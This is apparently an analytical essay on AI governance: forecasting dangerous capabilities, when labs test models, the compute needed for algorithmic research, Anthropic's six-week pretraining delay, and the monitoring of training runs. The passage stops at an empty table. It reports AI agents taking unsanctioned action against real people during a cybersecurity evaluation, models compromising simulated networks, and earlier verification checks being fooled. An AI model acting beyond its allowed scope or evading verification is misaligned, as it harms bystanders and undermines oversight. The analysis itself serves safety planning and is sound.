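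## Forecasting dangerous capabilities and deciding when to test for them

Developers and governments have to decide when to test models for dangerous skills. Thorough tests take time, and some precautions must be in place before a model exists, so forecasters try to predict these skills from training compute, scores on other tests, or the pace of past progress.

### From compute to loss, and from loss to a skill

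A scaling-law forecast has two steps. The forecaster first uses a formula such as Hoffmann and colleagues' to predict a planned model's loss, then estimates how well a model with that loss will do on a particular task. Both steps use data from smaller models.

OpenAI had an early success with this method. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on part of HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

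The same report describes a task where extrapolation would have failed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of whether it won. OpenAI's earlier models did worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

Predicting a model's skills from its loss is the less reliable of the two steps, because loss is an average over all kinds of text and a dangerous skill may depend on a tiny part of it. Long tasks also magnify small errors in a forecast. If a model completes each step of a 50-step task 98 per cent of the time, it finishes the whole task about 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it finishes about 60 per cent of the time, so an error of one percentage point in the per-step forecast becomes an error of about 24 points for the whole task.

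*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined data from two earlier projects and found no predictable relationship between loss and task score in most cases. Some scores rose and then fell, some showed no trend, and others jumped suddenly. A relationship that held in one experimental setup could fail in another. Better measurement might solve some of these problems, according to the paper. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of the field, cites a finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably.

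According to the review, models pre-trained on the same data have similar capabilities when they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size, architecture or the way they split text into tokens. Loss is therefore a good guide while the data stays the same, but developers rarely keep it the same for long, and better data was the main source of progress in Patel and Han's experiments.

Dangerous skills are especially hard to forecast with scaling laws. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* advises researchers to confirm that a task scales predictably before relying on one. They can't do that while every existing model scores zero on the task.

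### Predicting one test from others

Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided training new models by studying about 100 public ones. They found that a few underlying measures of capability could account for the models' scores on many benchmarks. With a single measure S, their law has two parts:

S = θ log C + ν

score = h / (1 + e^(−(α + βS)))

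C is training compute. The constants θ and ν describe how efficiently a family of models, such as Meta's Llama, turns compute into capability. The constants h, α and β describe the task and are the same for every family, and h is the highest possible score.

The second equation gives an S-shaped curve, so forecasters can sometimes use early low scores to predict a skill that seems to appear suddenly. Suppose models with capabilities of 2, 3 and 4 score 2, 5 and 12 per cent on a task where the highest possible score is 100 per cent. A forecaster could fit the curve to those three scores alone and predict 48 per cent at a capability of 6 and 86 per cent at 8.

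Better algorithms change θ and ν but not the task's curve, so a forecaster can measure a new model's capability with ordinary benchmarks and use the second equation without knowing the model's training compute. Ruan and colleagues predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent from simpler, non-agent tests. They also predicted how much models would gain from step-by-step reasoning and from taking the most common of several answers. But GPT-4 had already been public for a year, so the result is better evidence that the curve fits than that it can provide early warning.

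The method assumes that the relation between ordinary benchmarks and the skill stays the same. Reinforcement learning can change that relation by improving maths and programming much more than other skills. The forecaster also needs a benchmark score, which isn't available for a model that doesn't exist yet.

### Extending the trend over time

The simplest way to forecast the capabilities of future models is to plot the best results against their dates and extend the line. This needs no compute figures, and it includes gains from every source. But it assumes those sources will keep producing progress at the same overall pace.

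Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each AI model, which lets researchers compare models tested on different benchmarks. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

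METR instead measures a model's time horizon. Researchers estimate how long each task would take a skilled person, then find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, or 80 per cent of the time in a stricter version. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown from H0 to

H = H0 × 2^(t/d)

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI calculated from METR's data that the stricter horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The website Globaia puts METR's longest measured horizon at roughly 17 hours in April 2026. If that figure also doubled every 4.2 months, it would reach 170 hours, about a month of full-time work, around June 2027. METR could not check this forecast with its current tests, because it already treats measurements above 16 hours as less reliable.

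Both kinds of trend can change abruptly. Extending the older ECI trend to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month. Epoch AI compared several curves by how well each predicted data not used to fit it, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Reasoning models apparently caused the acceleration.

A forecast based on training compute would have missed this change too. GPT-4.5, the last and largest of OpenAI's main models without reasoning training, scored 137.6. DeepSeek-R1, released a month earlier and trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, scored 139.7. The margins of error overlap, but DeepSeek-R1 did at least about as well with a much smaller training run.

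### How the trends fared in 2026

Epoch AI fitted its reasoning trend to data from 1 September 2026. Its central forecast for 12 November was 168.0, with a 90 per cent prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and two days later Epoch AI's newsletter reported a score of 174 for the model. That was about six points above the central forecast, or five months ahead at the usual pace. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly matched the score, so it is less likely to be a fluke in one company's results.

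The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Epoch AI recalculates every score as new results arrive. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, and in November Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 169. If these recalculations also added two or three points to Fable 5.2's score, the model was only three or four points above the central line of the September forecast, well inside the interval.

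The choice of benchmarks also matters. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, outside estimates placed it on the trend of Epoch AI's general index. Anthropic's own version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. His best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more programming and agent tasks. To a government that watched only Epoch AI's index, the release would have looked ordinary.

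A new benchmark has no past scores from which to extrapolate. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently an agent learns to handle unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1 per cent. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, and it easily took first place, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, and Mowshowitz reports 79 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

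Ruan and colleagues' S-shaped curve could describe this rise after the fact, but scores near zero gave almost no information about when it would begin. A model close to learning a skill and one far from it can both score under 1 per cent. For a dangerous skill, testers can reduce this problem by giving partial credit, for instance by counting the stages of a task that a model completes.

High general scores don't guarantee success at practical work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that led its index. An attack also involves practical work, so a forecaster can't simply treat a particular index score as the danger level.

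### Did anyone foresee the jump in hacking skill?

AISI had unusually good data for forecasting hacking skill. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests of more than 30 frontier systems. The institute also measures time horizons for cybersecurity tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, so the trend seemed fairly robust.

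Then Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both estimates. AISI had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Doubling that task length every 8 months gives 29 minutes by late April 2026, and doubling it every 4.7 months gives 44 minutes. GPT-5.5, released that month, succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks, each of which takes an expert about eight hours or more. Mythos Preview did so on all six. Starting from another model would change the forecasts somewhat, but they would still be shorter than a full working day.

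These results understate what the models can do. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and without the limit the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. In AISI's other tests, raising the limit made frontier progress appear faster, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. A forecast based on a fixed limit can therefore underestimate how quickly capabilities will improve for an attacker who has no limit.

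AISI also tests whether models can take over whole simulated company networks:

| When AISI reported the result | Simulated network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones, a small network without active defenders | Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
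| May 2026 | Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before | The newer Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts |
| December 2026 | AISI's hardest network, with stronger security but no active defenders | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run |

AISI got the December result with the models' safeguards switched off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded on that network.

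The general index gave little sign of such a large change. Lee put GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 and GPT-6 Astra at 166, a difference of about three and a half months at the usual pace. The gap was much wider on hacking tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, reports that the success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

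None of these forecasts predicted when a model would first take over a particular network. AISI wrote in May that its evidence could not show when AI would reach any given capability threshold, or how well its hacking skills would work against defended real-world systems. The trend was still a general warning that those skills were rising over months rather than years. That was enough for AISI to start building harder tests and urge organisations to improve their basic security.

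Models are also likely to get better at hacking as they improve generally, even if no developer aims for it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that such skills increasingly arise as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. A forecaster who sees both improving can expect hacking to improve too, but can't predict which release will bring the largest gain.

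The most specific warning came from early tests. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, given the model's strong results in preliminary evaluations. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model at that level could attack well-protected systems with little or no human help. OpenAI then expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls. This warning was much more useful than any trend line for deciding how to handle Astra, but it came only after there was a model to test.

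Forecasts become more useful after a frontier model has shown a skill, because governments can then ask how soon others will have it. In mid-2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. In October Mantell and Stewart reported a gap of 6 to 7 months, based on Epoch AI's measure.

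If AISI's estimate of how far open models lag also applied to the April jump, open models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that the estimate can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat that jump. Defenders should still plan on having only until August to prepare, since anyone can run an open model with its safeguards removed.

### How the labs timed their tests

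AI companies first scheduled their tests by effective compute, which they hoped would track capability better than training compute alone. The table lists the triggers for testing in the original frameworks of three leading developers. The last two columns show the time between tests if, each year, training compute grows 4.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold or 10-fold.

| Framework | Growth in effective compute that required a test | Other triggers | Interval at 3× efficiency a year | Interval at 10× a year |
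|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4× | Every three months | 6.4 months | 4.4 months |
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2× | A major algorithmic breakthrough | 3.2 months | 2.2 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6× | Every three months of fine-tuning progress | 8.3 months | 5.6 months |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind meant their time limits to catch gains from post-training and better tools. At either rate of progress, these limits would also have required tests sooner than the compute triggers would. In practice, all three frameworks therefore implied tests roughly every two or three months.

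Anthropic built a safety margin into its tests, designing them to give a warning when a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. This margin was larger than the fourfold step between tests, so a model that fell just short of the warning level at one test should not have been able to reach the dangerous level before the next.

All three companies later revised these rules. Anthropic's October 2024 version kept the fourfold step but replaced the three-month limit with a threshold of six months' accumulated improvements in post-training and related methods. Its third version, from February 2026, relies on risk reports every three to six months. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version dropped the numbers. It calls for regular tests of the company's most powerful models, and for tests of any model that might bring an exceptional increase in capability.

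OpenAI's April 2025 version also has no numerical trigger. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as agents for internal use that substantially advance the frontier. Automated tests come first, and experts can then investigate more closely. This resembles the two-stage system that Heim and Koessler defend, except that automated tests replace compute as the first filter.

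The newer rules are harder for outsiders to enforce. An auditor with the company's data could calculate whether effective compute had doubled, but whether an agent "substantially" advances the frontier is a judgement, and a company that wants to move quickly has a reason to decide that it doesn't.

### When efficiency jumps between training runs

A more basic weakness of the old triggers was that the developer had to know how efficient a new method was before deciding whether to test the model. Suppose a company has tested a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and now plans a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Small experiments suggest that its new method is twice as efficient, so the company expects effective compute to triple and, because its trigger is a fourfold increase, plans no test.

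If the method turns out to be ten times as efficient in the full run, effective compute has grown 15-fold. The company has missed the trigger and exceeded Anthropic's sixfold safety margin by a factor of 2.5. Scale-dependent improvements make this mistake more likely because small experiments understate their benefit in large runs.

Tests during training can detect part of the jump. With the tenfold gain, the new model would match the old one after only 10^24 FLOP and pass the fourfold trigger at 4 × 10^24, about 27 per cent of the way through the run. The developer could notice the gain because loss would fall much faster than expected. A developer who tracked only training compute would not test until 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the whole run would use.

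However, loss cannot reflect gains from later reinforcement learning, and a test halfway through pre-training may miss skills that the finished model will have. The developer could instead estimate effective compute from benchmark scores after post-training, as the Rosetta Stone method does, but this only works well if those scores rise along with the dangerous skill.

GPT-6 Astra shows how that could fail. If four ECI points represent three and a half months of typical progress, effective compute grew about 2.1-fold at the lower rate in the table and 3-fold at the higher one. Either increase would have triggered testing under OpenAI's original rule, but not under a rule that requires a fourfold or sixfold increase. The conversion is rough because the margin of error on each ECI score is about as large as the difference between the models. Even so, a model can gain much more hacking skill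 without a large rise in its general score.

Setting a time limit between tests doesn't require measuring efficiency. If hacking time horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow about 1.6-fold in three months and 2.4-fold in six. But a fixed schedule can miss a jump that comes soon after a test until the next one. AISI found that the newer version of Mythos Preview was notably better at hacking than the one it had tested earlier, although Anthropic had not released a new model. Developers should therefore run cheap automated tests on every major update, including those they use only internally, and run thorough tests on a regular schedule.

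Goemans and colleagues also want developers to forecast capability overhang, meaning skills a model hasn't shown yet but could with better tools or more inference compute. A developer could estimate it by measuring how much the same model improves with different inference budgets and scaffolds. If the model's success rate is still rising at the largest budget, the developer should assume users will get better performance from it, and test again sooner than the schedule requires.

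Forecasts also matter because the tests themselves can be dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. AISI has since disclosed that AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cybersecurity evaluations. A forecast that is wrong by several months can still help if it leads testers to secure the test environment before they know whether the model is dangerous.

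## Whether algorithmic research itself needs large amounts of compute

Forecasters who extend a trend in capabilities assume that algorithms will keep improving at about the same rate. That rate may depend on compute, because researchers usually test a new method by training models with it. Compute used for these tests, rather than for the final training run, is called experiment compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) noted that developers with more chips can run more experiments.

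Much of the dispute over compute limits depends on how large experiments on new algorithms have to be. If researchers can judge a new algorithm only in training runs close to the frontier, governments that control large groups of chips can also slow algorithmic research, and a cap on training would stay effective for longer. But if a few chips are enough to find good algorithms, a cap does little to slow the research, and the case for restricting the research directly becomes stronger.

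### What published innovations cost

Before writing *The Closing Window*, Barnett tried to measure how much compute algorithmic research needs in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from earlier models. For each one, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the original research paper. He also recorded the combined peak speed of the researchers' chips.

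The table shows six of the innovations. The last column converts the total operations into time on eight H100 chips running at half their peak speed.

| Innovation | Total operations (FLOP) | Peak speed of the hardware (trillion FLOP per second) | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 9.0 × 10^18 | 23 | 38 minutes |
| AdamW, an optimiser | 1.8 × 10^19 | Unknown | 1.2 hours |
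| The Transformer | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 | 2.8 hours |
| RMSNorm, a normalisation step | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 | 9.6 hours |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compare tokens with one another | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 | 1.8 days |
| ZeRO, a way to spread training over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 | Needs about 50 H100s at once |

Barnett estimated that researchers could still have developed about half of the 36 innovations under either of two strict caps on each project: the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He thought even these results probably overstated the effect of caps, because researchers could design experiments that need less compute or run their chips for longer.

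MIRI has proposed limits of 16 H100s outside monitored sites and 10^22 FLOP for unapproved training runs. These limits would be looser than either cap, and every total in the table is less than a tenth of the FLOP limit.

However, the experiments are using more compute. Among innovations that took more than a negligible amount, the total rose about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.4), much faster than chips became cheaper. If the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Eight H100s would need eight years to do that much computation, so a cap could slow research much more than it would have in the past. But the trend is based on how much compute researchers used when they had plenty, which may be far more than they needed.

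### What an equal count hides

Barnett counted every innovation equally, although some mattered far more than others. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the move to Transformers accounted for about 72 per cent of the efficiency gain up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. The Transformer also took relatively little compute to develop. Weighting the innovations by their benefit would therefore make compute caps look even less effective over that period.

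The Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but researchers could already see it in tiny experiments. Forethought estimates that the advantage was about sixfold at 10^15 FLOP. Chinchilla's better balance of model size and data was much harder to find with little compute. According to Forethought, it made almost no difference at 10^20 FLOP but at least a tenfold difference at the frontier. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find it, then confirmed it with a run of about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Researchers under a strict compute cap might have missed this improvement, but they would have had little use for it until the cap was lifted.

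The count also mixes innovations that affect compute limits differently. Nine of the 36 used negligible compute because they do mathematically equivalent calculations faster, so researchers didn't have to train whole models to check them. If all nine are in the half that fits under the GPT-2 cap, only about a third of the others fit. These nine do little to weaken a threshold measured in FLOP, because a developer still performs roughly the same operations, only faster or with less memory. They matter more for limits on the number of chips. Some of them, such as ZeRO, need many chips to test, so a limit on hardware could stop innovations that a limit on operations would allow.

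Published papers rarely include failed experiments, but this may not matter much for the innovations that needed the least compute. Even if researchers tried 20 ideas for every success, each using the same amount of compute, an advance like the Transformer would take only 2.3 days on eight H100s. Confirming that a method still works in a large model could add far more compute, and Barnett's totals often leave this out.

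He also excluded post-training, which he thought might need smaller experiments, and innovations that companies have kept secret. At least some post-training research now takes a great deal of compute. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how reinforcement learning scales, enough to keep eight such chips running for nearly six years. Barnett's study is therefore good evidence that a cap would not have stopped many of the important pre-training ideas of the past decade, but much weaker evidence about current frontier research.

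### Trading researchers for compute

A cap on experiments would matter less if more researchers, or better ones, could make up for it. They might think harder about which experiments to run, for example, or learn more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study this trade-off with a production function, a formula economists use to relate inputs to output:

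F = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

F is effective research effort, K is experiment compute, L is the labour of human or AI researchers, and a is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The table gives both inputs equal weight and shows how much effective research effort grows when labour increases but compute stays the same.

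| Elasticity σ | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 330× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is above 1, adding labour can raise research effort without limit, even with compute fixed. If σ is below 1, effort approaches a ceiling set by compute. At σ = 0.5, a million times as much labour could at most double research effort.

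Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If researchers' pay rises relative to the price of compute and a company responds by using much more compute per employee, compute and researchers must be fairly easy to substitute for each other. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated σ at 2.58. At that value, a company would use about six times as much research compute per employee if pay doubled relative to the price of compute.

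Their second version measures compute by the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. If a typical experiment has to grow along with the largest models, ten times as much compute allows no extra experiments once training runs are also ten times larger. The estimate of σ then falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

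The two results differ because the price of compute fell sharply relative to pay, while the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay. But neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research.

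Barnett's data suggests an answer between the two versions. The compute used for published innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year, while frontier training compute grew four- to fivefold. At those rates, the compute used in experiments grew about fourfold for every tenfold increase in the largest training runs. The compute for published experiments therefore did not have to grow as fast as frontier training compute, though the compute for the follow-up tests that Barnett left out may have come closer to that rate.

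### Whether AI could speed up research without more chips

Substitution matters most if AI systems can do the work of human researchers. Better algorithms would then let the same chips run more AI researchers, who could find still better algorithms. Software-only acceleration means that progress speeds up in this way while the number of chips stays fixed. Whitfill and Wu describe the process with this equation:

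growth in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, and θ sets the overall speed of research. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the search for new ideas, and λ is below 1 if parallel researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If σ is above 1, progress keeps accelerating when φ + λ is above 1. If σ is below 1, compute eventually limits research effort, and progress keeps accelerating only if φ alone is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then also have produced an explosion.

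Suppose φ is 0.4, λ is 0.8 and algorithmic efficiency first doubles in six months. If AI labour can easily replace compute, each later doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before, and ten doublings take just under three years. If experiment compute is already the bottleneck, each later doubling takes about 52 per cent longer than the one before, and ten doublings take about 61 years. The true values of φ and λ are uncertain, but in this example the pace of progress depends heavily on σ.

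People who expect software-only acceleration can point out that researchers already save compute by testing ideas on small models and predicting the results at larger scales. A company whose research compute is a third of its training compute has enough for only a third of a full-size experiment, but it can run 333 experiments a thousandth of that size. If AI researchers could draw equally good conclusions from experiments ten times smaller, the company could run 3,333 without more chips. AI can also find faster ways to do existing calculations, and these speedups need little testing. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent.

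Sceptics reply that some ideas cannot be judged from small experiments. If Chinchilla's method had been tested only at 10^20 FLOP, even an excellent researcher would have had little evidence of its value. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that human labour could remain a bottleneck if AI can do only some parts of the research. Some models of an intelligence explosion do not address the objection about experiments. For instance, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when AI labour can replace human labour but leaves out experiment compute.

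Scale-dependent improvements probably account for most past gains in pre-training, and Forethought explains that they can support either side. They suggest that algorithms would have improved much more slowly if compute had stayed fixed, so trying to speed up research with the same chips might achieve less than hoped. But larger training runs may also make new kinds of improvement possible. If developers reached 10^32 FLOP before AI took over the research, AI might find many useful methods that do not work at today's scale, and past progress would be a poor guide to how much it could achieve.

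Forethought thinks the argument for adding limits on research is weaker because scale dependence makes a training cap last longer. *AI 2040*, a plan from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would let the largest training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought also doubts that limits on research would work under this plan, because scale-dependent methods become easier to notice as runs grow. If nobody had discovered the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might be a hundred times as efficient as an LSTM, and researchers could hardly miss it.

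Automating research also changes what a government achieves by controlling chips. Barnett thought American export controls were unlikely to slow algorithmic research in rival countries, which already had enough hardware for the experiments he studied. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States' ninefold advantage over China in AI compute gives it more AI researchers as well as more experiments. These views are compatible if Barnett's applies to research done mainly by people. Once AI systems do most of the work, the researchers themselves run on chips, so limiting chips would slow research even if every experiment were small. Better algorithms would gradually make the limits less effective by letting each chip do the work of more researchers.

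### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, and he said no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI companies need to slow down enough to develop the technology safely. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

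The next day, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research would continue. He thinks the Project's model slightly underestimates the effect.

A developer can recover much of the time lost to a delay. Suppose a training run takes 90 days and algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, which was Ho's best guess. After a six-week delay, the developer's methods are 1.3 times as efficient, so the new run matches the original model after 69 days. The model arrives 21 days late instead of 42. If the developer's supply of chips also grows 2.8-fold a year and the run can use the extra chips, the model is only 13 days late. Later models need not be late at all, so a capability that first appears in one of them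 could be delayed even less.

The Project's own, more elaborate model simulates the growth of effective compute and the gradual automation of AI research. One milestone is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that the original version used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for this milestone, but that they now prefer to use estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. The model also tracks AI's "research taste", or how well AI chooses and interprets experiments.

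ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, describes a modified version of the model and reports two assumptions of the original. The first is that compute grows about 2.8-fold a year, regardless of how fast AI progresses. The second is that research taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. The modified version separates the ability to predict which small-scale results will hold in larger experiments from the ability to tell whether those results reflect real usefulness. If the second ability improves by only half a standard deviation a year, AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027.

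The Project has also had to correct its model recently. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the Project had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent, even in its most aggressive forecast. It updated its forecasts partly by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, but could not firmly explain the error. METR's estimate does not prove that software-only acceleration is possible, because the supply of chips was also growing.

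The exact figure of two to three days therefore deserves little confidence. The Project's estimates for other measures are more useful for comparison, because they show which inputs matter most in its models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of capping the share of compute that companies use to make AI more capable.

| Measure | What it restricts | Estimated delay |
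|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay | The start of one pre-training run | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | The quality of AI researchers | About 2 weeks, for full automation of AI research |
| A 60- to 90-day wait | The quality of AI researchers | About 2 months, for full automation of AI research |
| A 15 per cent cap from January 2027 | Experiments, training and AI research labour | About a year, for the intelligence explosion |

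In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are longer than the waits because the waits apply to every new model. Research continues during each wait, but with slightly weaker AI. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo favour combining waiting periods with a cap on research compute, which would slow progress immediately. Larsen and Dean's cap also covers training runs and AI labour, so its much larger effect does not show that experiment compute alone is the bottleneck.

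Anthropic's delay could matter more than Lifland estimates if researchers need the next pre-training run to find out which methods work. They would get those results six weeks late, which would delay some later research. Anthropic may also have slowed its capabilities research by reassigning researchers. Roger Dearnaley, replying to StanislavKrym, reads Amodei's essay as saying that the company is moving a significant number of them from capabilities to alignment and safety.

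The delay could also speed up research if Anthropic used the chips reserved for pre-training to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu assumed a ratio of three units of training compute to one unit of research compute. At that ratio, moving all the training chips to research would quadruple experiment compute for six weeks. A pause in training is therefore most likely to slow algorithmic progress if it also limits how developers can use the idle chips.

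## What training-run monitoring can still detect

A limit on training, or on the use of idle chips during a pause, works only if someone can check that developers obey it. Rival countries need such checks most, since each would fear that the other was secretly training a powerful model. Training-run monitoring works best when the most capable models come from one long pre-training run. Better algorithms, reinforcement learning and inference all make monitoring harder.

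### How monitoring would work

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early design for monitoring training runs. It assumes that chip owners may cheat, but only if they think they can still appear to comply.

Governments would begin by finding the chips. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips, so an international body could count them as they left the factory and record each owner in a directory. Owners would report every sale, and inspectors would check serial numbers.

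Owners would then declare what their chips were doing and keep a transcript of each training run, containing the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the model saved along the way. At random moments, about once every ten days, each chip's built-in software would copy the part of the model in the chip's memory and record a hash, a short code computed from that copy. An owner could not later substitute a different model, because its hash would not match.

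Inspectors would examine chips at random and ask for the transcript behind each hash. They would check a transcript by rerunning a few short stretches of training, from one saved copy of the model to the next, and comparing the results. This check would have to run on chips that both sides trust and that have no outside connection, so the owner could prove its claims without handing over its data or model.

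This last step was only a proposal in 2023. Researchers had already fooled earlier versions of the re-running test, and Shavit left a secure version to future work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, still expected it to take one to five years to develop. They say governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. Inspectors can already count chips, install cameras, interview staff and read the code that a data centre runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise combines checks on the chips, checks on the surrounding equipment, and checks that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes.

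### From 100,000 chips to ten

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak, 100,000 chips would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. The table shows how many chips would finish smaller runs in the same time. Its power figures use Scher and Thiergart's estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts.

The last column applies Shavit's sampling method to a world with 10 million chips. The largest run uses 1 per cent of them, and each chip it uses has a 94 per cent chance of saving at least one copy in 29 days. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 0.94 per cent chance of revealing the run, so inspectors need to examine about 240 chips to have a 90 per cent chance of catching it.

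| Training compute | Chips for a 29-day run | Power | Chips to inspect every 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
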